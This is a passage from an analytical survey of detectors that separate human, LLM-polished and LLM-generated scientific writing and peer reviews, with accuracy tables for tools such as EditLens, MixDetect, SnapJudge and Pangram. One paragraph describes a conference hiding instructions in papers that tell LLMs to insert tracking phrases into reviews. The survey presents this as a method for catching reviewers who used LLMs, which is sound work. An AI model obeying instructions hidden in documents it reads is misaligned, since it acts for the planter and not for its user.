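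**Extraction errors.** Zhou and colleagues avoided PDF extraction errors by using abstracts from OpenReview, where ICLR publishes its papers and reviews. Huang and colleagues made the errors equal in both versions and also tested different inputs. Their detection rates for prose were 96% from LaTeX, 92% from extracted text, 93% from images, and 89% from OCR of the images. Each input has its own artefacts, but these are unlikely to explain why all four separated human from generated text so well.

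**Mathematical content.** Generated proofs might stand out because they contain errors or use a different argument from the human proof. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, judge the correctness of 1,100 pairs of proofs and rate the similarity of the two versions in each pair, along with the similarity of 1,000 pairs of prose passages. Their detectors caught only a few percentage points less of the generated text when the proof was correct or the passage was equivalent to the human one. The detectors flagged none of the incorrect human proofs.

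Formulas carry some of the signal. When Huang and colleagues removed the mathematics from passages or replaced it with placeholders, their LaTeX detector caught far fewer rewritten passages. The simple classifiers lost only about two points on proofs and one on prose when retrained without mathematical symbols, and they failed almost completely on symbols alone. The LaTeX detector, a large model, can evidently use differences in how people and LLMs write formulas that simple counts miss.

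Abstracts rarely contain references, so missing citations are unlikely to have helped Cong and Zhu's or Zhou and colleagues' detectors. They are more likely to help a detector trained on pairs like Miletić and Falk's, where GPT-3.5 often dropped references from body paragraphs. Removing the citations from both versions before training would show how much accuracy depends on them, but none of these studies reports doing so.

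## Can a detector measure how much was rewritten, and where?

Cong and Zhu's detectors give the same label to an abstract with a few smoothed phrases as to one that GPT-3.5 reworded throughout. A journal editor might want to tell these apart and know which sentences changed. Thai and colleagues built the detector EditLens to estimate how much a text was edited. Other researchers have trained detectors that mark single words, sentences or longer passages.

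### From a matched pair to a number

EditLens learns from examples whose degree of editing is known, so Thai and colleagues first compute that degree from each original and its edited version. One of their two methods uses embeddings and has three steps:

1. An embedding model called Linq-Embed-Mistral turns each version into a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. The cosine similarity compares the two lists. It is 1 for identical texts and falls as the texts move apart. The cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.
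3. A distance of 0.03 or less counts as 0, and a distance of 0.15 or more counts as 1. In between, the degree rises in a straight line.

When a distance *d* falls between the two cut-offs, the degree of editing is (*d* − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03). A distance of 0.08 gives 0.05 / 0.12, or about 0.42. Huang and colleagues use the same embedding model and cut-offs when they test SnapJudge on edited text.

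Thai and colleagues set the lower cut-off by reading small edits and deciding which ones left the authorship entirely human. To set the upper one, they had models write a new text to match each human one, then found the distance that best separated these generated texts from the most heavily edited ones. A degree of 1 therefore means that a text is roughly as far from its original as a newly generated text on the same subject would be.

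*Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025), a study of AI use in peer review, reports the average similarity between human-written reviews and versions of them that an LLM edited at four levels. The distances and degrees in the table are calculated from those averages.

| Editing requested | Average similarity | Cosine distance | Degree of editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.984 | 0.016 | 0 |
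| Moderate | 0.926 | 0.074 | 0.37 |
| Extensive | 0.862 | 0.138 | 0.90 |
| Maximum | 0.680 | 0.320 | 1 |

The degrees are only illustrative, because the study may have used a different embedding model, and distances from different models are not directly comparable. They still show that the scale flattens at the top. The maximum edits moved the reviews more than twice as far as the extensive edits did, but their degree is only 0.1 higher.

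The second method, "soft n-grams", calculates the fraction of short phrases in the edited text that closely match some phrase in the original, either word for word or in meaning. If a model only deletes sentences, every remaining phrase has a match, so the method detects no editing.

Yang and colleagues' Polish Ratio counts changed words directly, but neither of these methods does. Replacing "use" with "utilize" throughout a passage probably moves its embedding very little, but the Polish Ratio would count every replacement. A degree of 0.4 on one scale is therefore not equivalent to 0.4 on the other.

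Thai and colleagues checked the two methods against human judgement by showing three people 100 human texts, each with two AI-edited versions of similar length, and asking which version contained more AI edits. They then treated each method as a fourth judge and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.67 for cosine distance and 0.66 for soft n-grams when ties were ignored, and between 0.48 and 0.55 when ties were counted. The two methods therefore match people's impressions reasonably well, at least for general texts of 50 to 300 words, but the judges did not see any scientific papers.

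### Predicting the degree without the original

In practice, only the author has the original, so EditLens has to estimate the degree of editing from the edited text alone. Thai and colleagues use the pairs of original and edited text only to compute the target numbers, then train the model to predict those numbers from the edited versions.

The score estimates how heavily models have edited similar texts on average, so it cannot show how heavily a model edited a particular draft. Suppose the same polished paragraph could have come from a clean draft, with a rewriting degree of 0.1, or from a rough one, with a degree of 0.7. If both cases are equally common in the training data, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.4, which is wrong for either draft.

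The training set has 60,000 texts. The human ones are product reviews, stories from Reddit, educational web articles and news, written before about 2022. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash edited them or wrote matching texts from scratch. Thai and colleagues collected 303 editing prompts and kept separate ones for testing, so that the model could not just learn the effects of particular prompts. Their best versions fine-tune Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. They estimate the probability that a text falls in each of four ranges of editing, then average the midpoints of the ranges, weighted by those probabilities, to get a single score.

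On Saha and Feizi's polished texts, EditLens's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. The correlation was 0.62 for an earlier version of the commercial detector Pangram and about 0.33 for the zero-shot detectors. Pangram's scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1, while EditLens's rose with the amount of polishing.

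The scores also respond to AI editing rather than to change in general. A single AI edit raised the average score by 0.38 for human texts but lowered it by 0.05 for texts that were already AI-generated. When human experts edited AI-generated answers, the score fell in 89% of cases.

The right threshold for acting on a score depends on the version of the detector. Thai and colleagues' best cosine version uses a threshold of 0.039 to separate human text from text with any AI involvement. For a version built on Llama, Shan and colleagues treat scores below 0.16 as human, scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as edited, and higher scores as generated. A score of 0.1 would therefore count as AI involvement in the first version and as human writing in the second.

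### Does the score work on scientific text?

Huang and colleagues tested the Llama version of EditLens on arXiv passages that open-weight models had reworked in three ways. The table gives the share of these passages that EditLens detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Treatment of the human passage | Prose | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Model rewrote it one sentence at a time | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Model rewrote it as a whole | 7.1% | 1.5% |
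| Model wrote it again from an outline | 65.9% | 19.2% |

At the same false-positive rate, the detector caught 59% of the edited texts in EditLens's own test set. Detection rates rise with the extent of the rewriting, so the score carries some information about scientific prose. But at a threshold strict enough to protect human authors, the detector misses almost all polished passages, probably partly because its training data contain nothing like a methods section or a proof. The larger version that Thai and colleagues found best might do better than the one Huang and colleagues tested.

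Huang and colleagues also measured how well detectors rank texts by how much they were edited, using Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they agree completely. They averaged the results over their own arXiv passages and three general datasets.

| Detector | Average correlation with the degree of editing |
|---|---|
| EditLens (Llama version) | 0.651 |
| SnapJudge | 0.649 |
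| Huang and colleagues' text detector | 0.624 |
| EditLens (RoBERTa version) | 0.561 |
| Binoculars | 0.420 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.345 |

SnapJudge was trained only on passages labelled human or AI, yet it ranks texts by degree of editing about as well as EditLens. A detector's confidence that a text is AI-generated seems to rise with the amount of editing, so a rough ranking may not require training on degrees of editing. The figures average over four datasets, only one of them scientific, so they do not show how well any of these detectors ranks polished papers. With a correlation of 0.65, the estimate for a single paragraph can also be far off.

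### Word by word: MixDetect

*MixDetect* estimates editing for each word. It also starts from pairs of original and edited texts, but it must match the words in one version to those in the other. It first finds runs of words that appear in both versions, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and uses them as fixed points. Between these points, it pairs the remaining words to maximize the total similarity of their contextual embeddings, while keeping the pairs in the same order in both texts.

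Each word in the edited version is then labeled as kept, substituted or inserted. A kept word counts as unedited. A substituted word's edit intensity is 1 minus its similarity to the word it replaced. An inserted word has no counterpart in the original and gets the maximum intensity of 1.

As an example, suppose an author writes "We also show that the method works" and a model returns "Additionally, we demonstrate that the proposed method works". If "show" and "demonstrate" have a similarity of 0.8, the alignment should give these labels:

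| Word in the edited version | Label | Edited | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| additionally | inserted | 1 | 1 |
| we | kept | 0 | – |
| demonstrate | substituted for "show" | 1 | 0.2 |
| that, the | kept | 0 | – |
| proposed | inserted | 1 | 1 |
| method, works | kept | 0 | – |

Scope is the share of words edited, here 3 of 8, or 0.375. The average intensity across those three words is (1 + 0.2 + 1) / 3, or 0.73. Multiplying the two gives an overall magnitude of 0.275. Very different edits can have the same magnitude. A text with 60% of its words edited at an intensity of 0.2 and one with 15% edited at 0.8 both come to 0.12.

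The example also shows two weaknesses of the labels. "Additionally" means the same as "also", but it counts as a new word because it has moved to the other side of "we". The deletion of "also" gets no label, because only words in the edited version are labeled. Deletions matter in scientific writing because rewriting often removes hedges, and deleting "largely" from a claim may change it more than replacing ten verbs.

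*MixDetect* trains a model to estimate two things for each word: the probability that AI editing affected it, and the intensity of that editing. The intensity output learns only from words that a model edited. If it also had to learn an intensity of zero for every unchanged word, it would partly repeat the job of the probability output. Like EditLens, the trained detector needs only the edited text. The "Edit-Only" version learns from human and edited texts. The "Full" version also learns from generated texts, in which every word counts as edited with an intensity of 1.

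### How accurate are the word scores?

Both versions reached an AUROC of 0.885 on individual words, using EditLens's test data.

That figure probably makes finding the edits in a given paragraph look easier than it is. It comes from ranking the words of all the texts together, so a detector can score well by giving every word in a heavily edited text a high score and every word in a human text a low one. *MixDetect* also reports average precision, which is high when the edited words are near the top of the ranking. For Edit-Only, it was about 0.84 when all the words were ranked together, but 0.68 when each text's words were ranked separately. The two figures are not fully comparable because the share of edited words varies between texts, but the lower one is closer to the performance an editor would see when looking for changes within a paragraph.

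The intensity estimates are weaker. The average predicted intensity rose from 0.59 for small substitutions to 0.73 for large ones and 0.82 for insertions, but among substituted words the correlation between predicted and actual intensity was only 0.38. Averaging over a whole text raised it to 0.64, compared with 0.88 for scope, so *MixDetect* is better at estimating how many words a model changed than how much it changed them.

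A variant that predicted a single score for each word, instead of separating the two outputs, reached a higher AUROC (0.945) but could not distinguish a light edit across much of the text from a heavy edit to a small part of it.

In tests on Saha and Feizi's texts, the estimated scope rose steadily as the prompts asked for heavier polishing, while the intensity hardly changed. Models seem to respond to such requests mainly by changing more of the text, so distinguishing scope from intensity may be useful.

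*MixDetect* also includes a test relevant to whether these detectors would penalise authors for revising their own work. It uses 86 sets of texts, each with a human draft, a human revision of that draft and an AI-edited version. The average magnitude was 0.011 for both human versions and 0.594 for the AI-edited ones, and the AI-edited version scored highest in every set. The sample is small, though, and includes no scientific papers.

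To classify whole texts as human, edited or generated, *MixDetect* averages the word scores and applies two thresholds. The Full version reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three classes) of 0.916, compared with 0.848 for Edit-Only and 0.881 for a RoBERTa version of EditLens. Thai and colleagues reported 0.904 for the largest version of EditLens, apparently on the same test data, so the improvement over it is small. A high macro-F1 does not guarantee a low false-positive rate, so 0.916 does not mean that the detector would be safe to use on individual authors. The ethics statement in *MixDetect* advises against using the scores as the sole basis for accusations of misconduct.

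*MixDetect* trained on EditLens's reviews, stories, web articles and news, so its word-level results are also weak evidence of how well it would work on papers. Technical terms and formulas usually have to stay the same when a paper is rewritten, so a detector shouldn't treat an unchanged formula in a rewritten sentence as evidence of human wording.

### Marking sentences and longer stretches

Most earlier work on locating machine text looked for longer units. PASTED, a 2024 dataset, was made for finding stretches of text that a model had paraphrased. The DAGPap24 competition, also in 2024, had teams find the altered parts of scientific articles. Sci-SpanDet (October 2025), a detector for scientific text, reached a Span-F1 of 74.36 out of 100 on a dataset of 100,000 samples. Span-F1 combines precision and recall for whole stretches of text, so a detector can lose points for misplacing the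 boundaries even when it finds the right area. The score does not measure how often the detector would mark a stretch in an untouched paper.

Huang and colleagues measured something simpler, the share of a page that AI wrote. They put a generated passage back into its paper and cropped images from the page that included some of the surrounding human text. A model then estimated what share of the text's height in each image was AI-generated. Its estimates were off by 5.5 percentage points on average.

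SnapJudge first has to decide whether an image contains any AI text. At a threshold set for a 0.1% false-positive rate, it detected 88% of images whose text was entirely AI-generated, but only 66% of those in which less than a quarter was. The estimator gives only a total for the image and doesn't mark which lines are AI-generated.

These passages were generated from scratch and surrounded by human text, so there was a real boundary to find. Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, OpAI-Bench, for the harder test of polished sentences. It draws on four kinds of writing, including 3,762 scientific abstracts of at least ten sentences. LLMs produced eight further versions of each human text in sequence, each with more edited sentences than the last. The edits included polishing, paraphrasing, shortening and expanding.

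The table shows how well two detectors labeled each sentence in the abstracts as human or AI. The detectors are Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and AdaLoc, which is designed to find machine-generated sentences in human documents.

| Sentences edited | Claude Haiku, accuracy | Claude Haiku, F1 | AdaLoc, accuracy | AdaLoc, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | – | 97% | – |
| 15% | 51% | 26% | 80% | 6% |
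| 50% | 50% | 52% | 48% | 5% |
| All | 72% | 83% | 6% | 11% |

Neither Claude Haiku nor AdaLoc could be used to find a polished sentence in an abstract. Claude Haiku flagged nearly half of the sentences in untouched abstracts. When 15% of the sentences were edited, its F1 score was 26%, about the same as flagging every sentence would have scored. AdaLoc had few false positives, mainly because it flagged almost nothing. Even when every sentence was edited, it flagged only 6% of them.

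Bsharat and colleagues label every word of an edited sentence as AI, including words the model did not change. *MixDetect* would label those words as kept. A detector can therefore do well under one labeling scheme and poorly under the other, so scores for "finding the AI text" are comparable only when the labels mean the same thing.

### Do authors use models evenly within a paper?

Searching for isolated passages assumes that rewriting is concentrated in parts of a paper. *GPT Editors, Not Authors* (DeHaan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 2,408 arXiv papers from January 2023 to May 2025 and concluded that authors who use LLMs apply them evenly across a paper, mostly to edit or translate.

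Their method had four steps:

1. They took 205 papers from 2021 and had GPT-3.5 regenerate the abstract, introduction and conclusion of each.
2. From two thirds of these pairs, they computed a score for each word, positive if it was more common in GPT-3.5's versions and negative if it was more common in the originals. "Delve" scored high and "because" scored low.
3. They added up the word scores from the start of each newer paper to the end. If LLM-typical words are clustered in one place, the running total changes direction there. An algorithm called PELT finds such changes and charges a penalty for each one it adds.
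4. They raised the penalty until PELT found no more changes. The higher the final penalty, the more clustered the LLM-typical words.

Papers with patchy LLM use should have both more LLM-typical words and more clustering. After DeHaan and colleagues corrected for length, the correlation between the two was −0.02, not significantly different from zero. But word scores were correlated across sections (0.56 to 0.62), as one would expect if authors treated all three sections alike.

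If this is right, comparing a paragraph with the rest of the same paper would rarely help, because the rest would be rewritten too. A researcher would do better to combine the evidence from all of a paper's passages.

The evidence is weak, however. DeHaan and colleagues tested their method by adding a new GPT-written paragraph to papers from 2021, which made them about a fifth longer. The average clustering score rose from 0.39 to 0.45, but scores varied between papers, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.13. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a paper with an added paragraph would score higher than an untouched one only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

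A method this noisy could easily miss LLM use limited to a paragraph in some papers. If 10% of the newer papers contained a paragraph newly written by an LLM, and it raised their LLM-word scores by a full standard deviation, the expected correlation would be only about 0.03. With 2,408 papers, a correlation must exceed about 0.04 to be significant, so the study would probably not have detected it. A paragraph that an LLM only polished would raise the score even less, and DeHaan and colleagues did not test that case.

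In the same check, texts that GPT-3.5 had regenerated in full were less clustered than the originals, with an average of 0.34. If many authors had rewritten whole papers, papers with more LLM-typical words should therefore have been less clustered, giving a negative correlation. A correlation near zero could mean that most of these papers contained little LLM text, or that the effects of whole-paper and patchy rewriting cancelled each other out.

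Topic could also explain the correlations between sections. The words that scored as most typical of GPT-3.5 include "classification", "synchronization" and "overflow", which reflect a paper's topic as much as its style. A paper about classification would use the word in all three sections, whoever wrote them. Computing the same correlations for papers from 2021 would show how much of the effect comes from topic, but DeHaan and colleagues do not report them.

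They acknowledge that their sample covers only arXiv, that other models have different vocabularies from GPT-3.5, and that the lack of a signal does not rule out partial generation. Their method also cannot distinguish a paper that a model edited throughout from one it wrote entirely. Because they analyzed only the abstract, introduction and conclusion, they could not detect differences between sections such as the introduction and the methods.

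The method would also have missed the uneven use of models in Huang and colleagues' own paper, where they polished the main text but generated most of the first draft of the appendix. A more informative test would be to take complete papers from before ChatGPT, have a current model polish one section of each, and measure how often a detector identifies that section.

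## Can polished text be told from fully generated text?

Many conferences and publishers allow authors to polish text with a language model but forbid them to generate it. An editor enforcing these rules therefore has to do more than detect that a model was used and must tell polished text from generated text.

### Rules that allow polishing

The most explicit rules apply to peer reviewers. EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference, told reviewers that LLMs could help them paraphrase, check grammar and proofread, but could not supply the review's content. The machine-learning conference ICLR had a similar rule in 2026, and so do ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for several language-processing conferences, and the publisher Taylor & Francis. In 2025, ICML, another machine-learning conference, banned reviewers from using LLMs at all. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing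 Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) compares these rules and tests whether they can be enforced with current detectors.

Authors more often face disclosure rules like those described earlier. Huang and colleagues note that NeurIPS and Springer Nature also have such rules. Some organisers go further. In 2026, the NeurIPS track for position papers rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without review because Pangram had labelled a large share of their text as AI-generated. If Pangram often mistook polished text for generated text, some of those rejections would have been unfair.

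### Polished peer reviews

Saha and colleagues started from 3,499 reviews that people wrote for conferences between 2013 and 2017. They then had LLMs produce further reviews of the same papers in four ways:

- **Generated from the paper.** The LLM received the paper and the conference's reviewing guidelines.
- **Generated with advice.** The LLM also received general tips on how to write a good review.
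- **Expanded from key points.** The LLM received the paper and the main points of a human review, and elaborated on them. On average, 163 words of points became a review of 679 words.
- **Polished.** The LLM saw only the human review, and the prompt told it to improve the language and keep the content.

Under a rule that allows only polishing, the polished reviews are the only ones that comply. Saha and colleagues kept these close to the originals by discarding any that were more than 1.25 times as long.

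They made a simpler set of reviews with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, using one prompt for each kind of review. They made a harder set with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three open-weight models, using at least four prompts for each kind. The table gives the share of the harder set that each detector labelled as AI. GPTZero is a commercial detector like Pangram, and the log-likelihood detector measures how predictable the text is.

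| Detector | Generated from the paper | Generated with advice | Expanded from key points | Polished | Untouched human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.0 | 97.0% | 99.3% | 92.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPTZero | 96.0% | 95.8% | 89.4% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 68.2% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Log-likelihood | 46.0% | 40.9% | 30.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Binoculars | 21.6% | 22.3% | 14.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

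Binoculars and the log-likelihood detector rarely flag polished reviews, but they also miss most of the generated ones. Pangram and GPTZero separate the two fairly well, flagging generated reviews at about 30 times the rate of polished ones. Whether that is good enough depends on how many false accusations a conference will accept, which is why Saha and colleagues call the rules unenforceable. NeurIPS received over 75,000 reviews in 2025, so a 3% error rate could mean 2,250 wrongful accusations.

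That number applies only if every reviewer polished their review, since Pangram labelled none of the untouched human reviews as AI. If instead 20% of the 75,000 reviews were generated, 40% polished and 40% untouched, Pangram would label about 14,550 generated and 930 polished reviews as AI, so about 6% of the accused reviewers would have only polished their reviews. The labels would be useful for choosing which reviews a person should read more closely, but they would not be acceptable as proof of misconduct.

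The risk of a polished review being labelled as AI can also vary with the model used, even among reviewers who follow the same rule. Pangram labelled 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 as AI, 5.3% of those polished by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.5% of those polished by Qwen 3. GPTZero's rates ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5 to 9.2% for Qwen 3.

Banning LLMs altogether would not solve the problem, at least with Pangram. Pangram and GPTZero, the two commercial detectors, both have a "Mixed" label as well as "AI" and "Human", and a conference with a ban would have to penalise reviews labelled "Mixed" too. Even then, Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews as "Human", so about three quarters of the reviewers who broke the ban by polishing would go undetected. GPTZero labelled only 10.5% of the polished reviews as "Human".

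### When polishing adds content

Polishing can also become generation if the LLM adds new content. Saha and colleagues found that LLMs sometimes add their own criticisms when a reviewer asks only for better language. This happened more often when the prompt included the paper, set a generous word limit, or lacked an instruction to preserve the content.

In one example, the human reviewer praised the results and asked whether the authors trained on small batches of data. The polished version recommended rejection, asked for more experiments and suggested discussing another line of research, none of which appears in the printed excerpt of the original. Pangram labelled as AI about 20% of reviews polished in such ways. The label is harsh, since much of the content came from a person, but these reviewers had unintentionally broken the rule.

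The 3.1% in the table comes from reviews made with careful prompts. Saha and colleagues checked by hand that the wrongly flagged reviews contained no new technical content. One of the originals called a theory "just a naive handwaving", and the polished version criticized the authors for "relying on unsubstantiated claims". The criticism is the same, yet Pangram labelled the original as human and the polished version as AI.

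Other kinds of help gave mixed results:

- **Grammarly.** Saha and colleagues accepted every suggestion that the writing tool made on 100 human reviews. Pangram labelled 89 of the results as "Human", 11 as "Mixed" and none as "AI".
- **Translation.** They translated human reviews into German, Chinese and Japanese with one program and back into English with another. Pangram labelled at least 1% of the results as "AI", and 4.5% for one combination.
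- **Personal style.** They added instructions such as "use British English" and "use short sentences" to the polishing prompts. Pangram still labelled 2.4% of the reviews as "AI".
- **Disguise.** They ran polished reviews from the simpler set through Undetectable AI, a service that rewords text to evade detectors. GPTZero's rate rose from 3% to 66%, while Pangram's hardly changed.

The last result means that authors who have only polished a draft may look much more suspicious if they try to hide the polishing.

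Saha and colleagues tried to improve detection with information that only a conference has. Giving the zero-shot detectors parts of the reviewed paper helped them find generated reviews, but doubled Fast-DetectGPT's error rate on polished reviews to 9.5%. Comparing each review with 45 LLM-written reviews of the same paper also left an error rate of at least 4%. A RoBERTa classifier trained on their own data did better, catching at least 99.9% of the generated and expanded reviews in the harder set and wrongly flagging 1.4% of the polished ones, but only when the test reviews came from the same models as the training reviews.

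ICML 2026 identified reviewers who had used LLMs after agreeing not to, without analysing their writing style. It hid instructions in the papers it sent out, telling LLMs to insert two specific phrases into any review they wrote from the file. The phrases were drawn at random from a list of 170,000, so a review was very unlikely to contain both by chance. The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, and someone checked every case by hand. Journals can't use this method on authors because authors create the files themselves.

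### From a review to a whole paper

The reviews in these tests have about 350 words, so Pangram usually judges each one as a single window of text. A paper has many windows, and the NeurIPS track rejected only papers in which Pangram had flagged at least half of them. If Pangram wrongly flagged each window of a polished 7,000-word paper (20 windows) with a probability of 3%, independently of the others, the chance of it flagging ten or more would be less than one in a billion.

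However, the windows of a paper are not independent, because they share an author and often a rewriting model and a prompt, which all affect the error rate. In the extreme case, Pangram would flag either every window of a polished paper or none, and 3% of polished papers would be wrongly rejected. The track had about 967 submissions, so even if every author had only polished their paper, that would explain about 30 of the 178 rejections. Less careful prompts could raise the number, given the 20% rate for reviews to which the LLM had added content.

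Saha and colleagues warn against applying their rate to whole papers in either direction. The organisers also took precautions, such as using smaller, 100-word windows and checking authors' declarations of AI use. Most of the rejections therefore probably did not result from mistaking polished text for generated text, but the review data can't rule this out for an individual paper.

### Light and heavy polishing

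The same detectors did much worse in an earlier study by Saha and Feizi (a different Saha). Pangram flagged 43% of texts that Llama 2 had polished with "extremely minor" changes, GPTZero flagged 65%, and ZeroGPT, another commercial detector, flagged 32%.

The thresholds explain much of the difference. Saha and Feizi chose the threshold for each detector that best separated 300 human texts from 300 generated ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, this was 0.01 for Pangram and 0.03 for GPTZero. Pangram's threshold works well if every text is either untouched or generated, and it flagged none of the 300 human texts. It works badly for polished text, because even a slight trace of a model is enough to flag a text as AI. The peer-review study used Pangram's own labels, which allow a good deal of editing before a text counts as AI.

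Llama 2 is also an extreme case. For "extremely minor" polishing, the detectors flagged an average of 45% of its texts as AI-generated, compared with 25% to 32% for the other models. Saha and Feizi interpret the gap as a bias against older and smaller models, but heavier editing may account for part of it. They removed polished texts that had moved too far from their originals in meaning, which excluded about a third of Llama 2's texts at this level but only 1% of GPT-4o's, so Llama 2 probably made larger changes than the prompt allowed.

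The models generally did not follow instructions about the amount of polishing closely. The edit distance between the two versions averaged 0.02 when the prompt asked GPT-4o to change 1% of the words, and only 0.38 when it asked for 75%. A detector that responds correctly to the amount of editing could therefore still show a smaller rise than the prompts suggest.

Detectors flagged polished abstracts of scientific papers less often than the five other kinds of text. After the lightest polishing, the average detector flagged 16% to 31% of abstracts, compared with 33% to 56% of transcripts of talks. With three of the larger models, including GPT-4o, the rate for abstracts fell as the polishing became heavier. Saha and Feizi suggest that a model writes more like a person when it has more freedom. These figures are rough because the study has only 50 original abstracts, but an editor could not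 use such scores to judge how much an author had relied on a model.

Huang and colleagues later ran newer detectors on the same polished texts with much stricter thresholds. In the table, the false-positive rate is 0.1% for EditLens and Fast-DetectGPT and 0.01% for Huang and colleagues' own detectors.

| Polishing requested | Fast-DetectGPT | EditLens (Llama version) | Huang and colleagues' text detector | SnapJudge |
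|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely minor | 1.5% | 7.8% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Minor | 1.3% | 12.9% | 4.4% | 3.2% |
| Slightly major | 1.1% | 45.6% | 16.2% | 14.2% |
| Major | 1.4% | 65.1% | 44.0% | 40.8% |

The trained detectors now rarely flag lightly polished text, but they flag text much more often as the editing gets heavier. The last row is still a problem for anyone enforcing a rule that allows polishing, because a two-label detector would call about two fifths of the heavily polished texts AI.

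### Why one score is not enough

Raising a detector's threshold to avoid flagging polished text can make it miss most fully generated text. Huang and colleagues trained two-label detectors that flagged between 17% and 42% of Saha and colleagues' polished reviews, depending on the detector, even when they flagged only 0.005% of human text. Huang and colleagues then raised each threshold until the detector flagged at most 1% of the polished reviews. At those thresholds, SnapJudge caught only 12% of the LLM-written reviews in the harder set, and the text detector caught 2%.

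A single score ranks texts from human to AI. Many polished texts score as high as generated ones, so no threshold can keep them apart. Huang and colleagues therefore trained versions of their detectors that give each window of text three scores: *h* for human, *g* for generated and *p* for polished. The decision has two steps:

1. Compute *s* = ln(e^*g* + e^*p*) − *h*, which combines the evidence for both kinds of machine involvement and compares it with the evidence for a human. If *s* is below a first threshold, the label is "human".
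2. Otherwise, compute *g* − *p*. If this reaches a second threshold, the label is "generated". If not, it is "polished".

Suppose the first threshold is 6 and the second is 0 (both invented for this example), and a window has *h* = 2, *g* = 1 and *p* = 9. Then *s* is 7, which exceeds 6, and *g* − *p* is −8, which is below 0, so the label is "polished". If *h* were 6 instead, *s* would be 3. The probability that a model was involved would still be about 95%, but the label would be "human", because the detector requires very strong evidence before it reports machine involvement.

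Huang and colleagues set the first threshold so that only 0.005% of human passages exceed it, which protects authors who write without a model. The second protects authors who use a model only to polish their text. To set it, the researchers had open-weight models polish human-written passages and chose a value at which the detector calls at most 0.1% of the polished passages "generated". The table shows how the text and image versions of the detector labelled new passages.

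| True origin | Text: human | Text: polished | Text: generated | SnapJudge: human | SnapJudge: polished | SnapJudge: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human prose | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Polished prose | 34.5% | 65.4% | 0.1% | 29.3% | 70.6% | 0.1% |
| Generated prose | 21.3% | 0.1% | 78.6% | 12.3% | 4.2% | 83.5% |
| Polished proofs | 67.4% | 32.3% | 0.3% | 68.8% | 31.1% | 0.1% |
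| Generated proofs | 23.4% | 0.1% | 76.6% | 15.9% | 4.5% | 79.5% |

The version for LaTeX source recognised more of the polished passages, with 81% for prose and 56% for proofs.

Nearly all the errors favour the author, because the detector mostly mistakes LLM-polished or generated text for human writing. In a set of 10,000 passages, of which people wrote 6,000 unaided, LLMs polished 3,000 and LLMs generated 1,000, the text version would label 789 passages "generated", and only 3 of those would be polished. It would label about 7,250 passages "human", but 1,250 of those (17%) would be LLM-polished or generated. A "generated" label would therefore be strong evidence that an LLM generated the passage, while a "human" label would be weak evidence that a person wrote it unaided.

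### The three-label detector on the peer reviews

Huang and colleagues also tested the new detectors on Saha and colleagues' reviews. They kept the thresholds they had set on scientific passages and did not train on any reviews, so this is a fairly demanding test. The table covers the harder set. For the commercial detectors, "polished" means the "Mixed" label, and its share is the remainder after subtracting the shares of the other two labels.

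| Detector | LLM-written reviews called generated | Polished reviews called generated | Polished reviews called polished | Polished reviews called human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.0 | 93–99% | 3.1% | 22% | 74.7% |
| GPTZero | 89–96% | 3.4% | 86% | 10.5% |
| Huang and colleagues' text detector | 97.9% | 2.3% | 46.1% | 51.6% |
| SnapJudge | 96.5% | 0.4% | 44.3% | 55.4% |

SnapJudge wrongly labeled polished reviews "generated" about an eighth as often as Pangram did, with little loss in detection. On the simpler set, it made this mistake 0.2% of the time, compared with 3.0% for Pangram. None of the 468 human reviews in the test received a machine label. In the earlier example of 75,000 reviews, using SnapJudge would reduce the number of wrongly accused reviewers from 930 to about 120.

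This partly answers Saha and colleagues' pessimism, since detectors can tell polished text from generated text much better than they could in the tests of early 2026. But 120 wrongful accusations are still too many for automatic penalties, and Saha and colleagues want an error rate far below 0.1%. The text version, which is easier to apply to a review pasted into a web form, improved only slightly on Pangram. The two studies also share an author, Danish Pruthi, so a test by an unconnected group would be useful.

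The polished label also works on some other kinds of text. A third of Saha and Feizi's heavily polished texts passed the first threshold, and those leaned clearly towards "polished" rather than "generated". However, the detector hardly ever uses the polished label on recent arXiv papers. Huang and colleagues' online demonstration currently merges "polished" with "human" and reports only generated text as AI.

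### Papers that people edited

Many authors who are not native speakers of English pay an editor to improve their manuscripts, which has effects similar to polishing by a model. If detectors react to good English rather than to machine-written text, they might flag manuscripts that a person edited. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested this on 135,389 documents from the editing company Wordvice, each in the author's version and in a version edited by a native speaker. Wordvice employs one of the three researchers. About 53% of the documents came from its academic service and 38% from its service for admission essays, so the results do not describe research papers alone.

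The editors changed the texts moderately. The median document had 196 edits, and its length changed by only a few words. Sentences became slightly shorter and words slightly longer. Company rules allowed editors to use AI tools to catch mechanical errors but not to rewrite text.

Park and colleagues ran 13 freely available detectors on both versions and flagged every text that scored above 0.5. The table gives results for the 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022, which people almost certainly wrote and edited without a chatbot, so every flag counts as a false alarm.

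| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
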